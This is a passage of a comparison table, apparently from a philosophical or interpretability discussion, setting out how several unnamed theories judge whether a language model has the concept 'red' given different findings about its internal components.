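| Exclusive, but tied to the string | No concept of red | Represents the word at most | Represents the word, if the model uses it | No concept of red: most of its relations are missing | No concept of red |
| General and used, but not exclusive | No concept of red, despite the good answers | Represents red if training favoured it for tracking red | Represents red | Has the concept if the component, perhaps with others, plays red's role | Has the concept |
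| Exclusive and general, but unused | Requirement met, but the concept doesn't follow | Doesn't represent red, unless it was useful earlier in training | Carries information about red without representing it | This component plays no part, though other states may fill the role | Has the concept |
| No component found, relations intact | No concept of red | Undecided: a pattern across many components may have the function | Undecided until researchers find a pattern that the model uses | Has the concept, unless it also needs a tie to perception | Has the concept |
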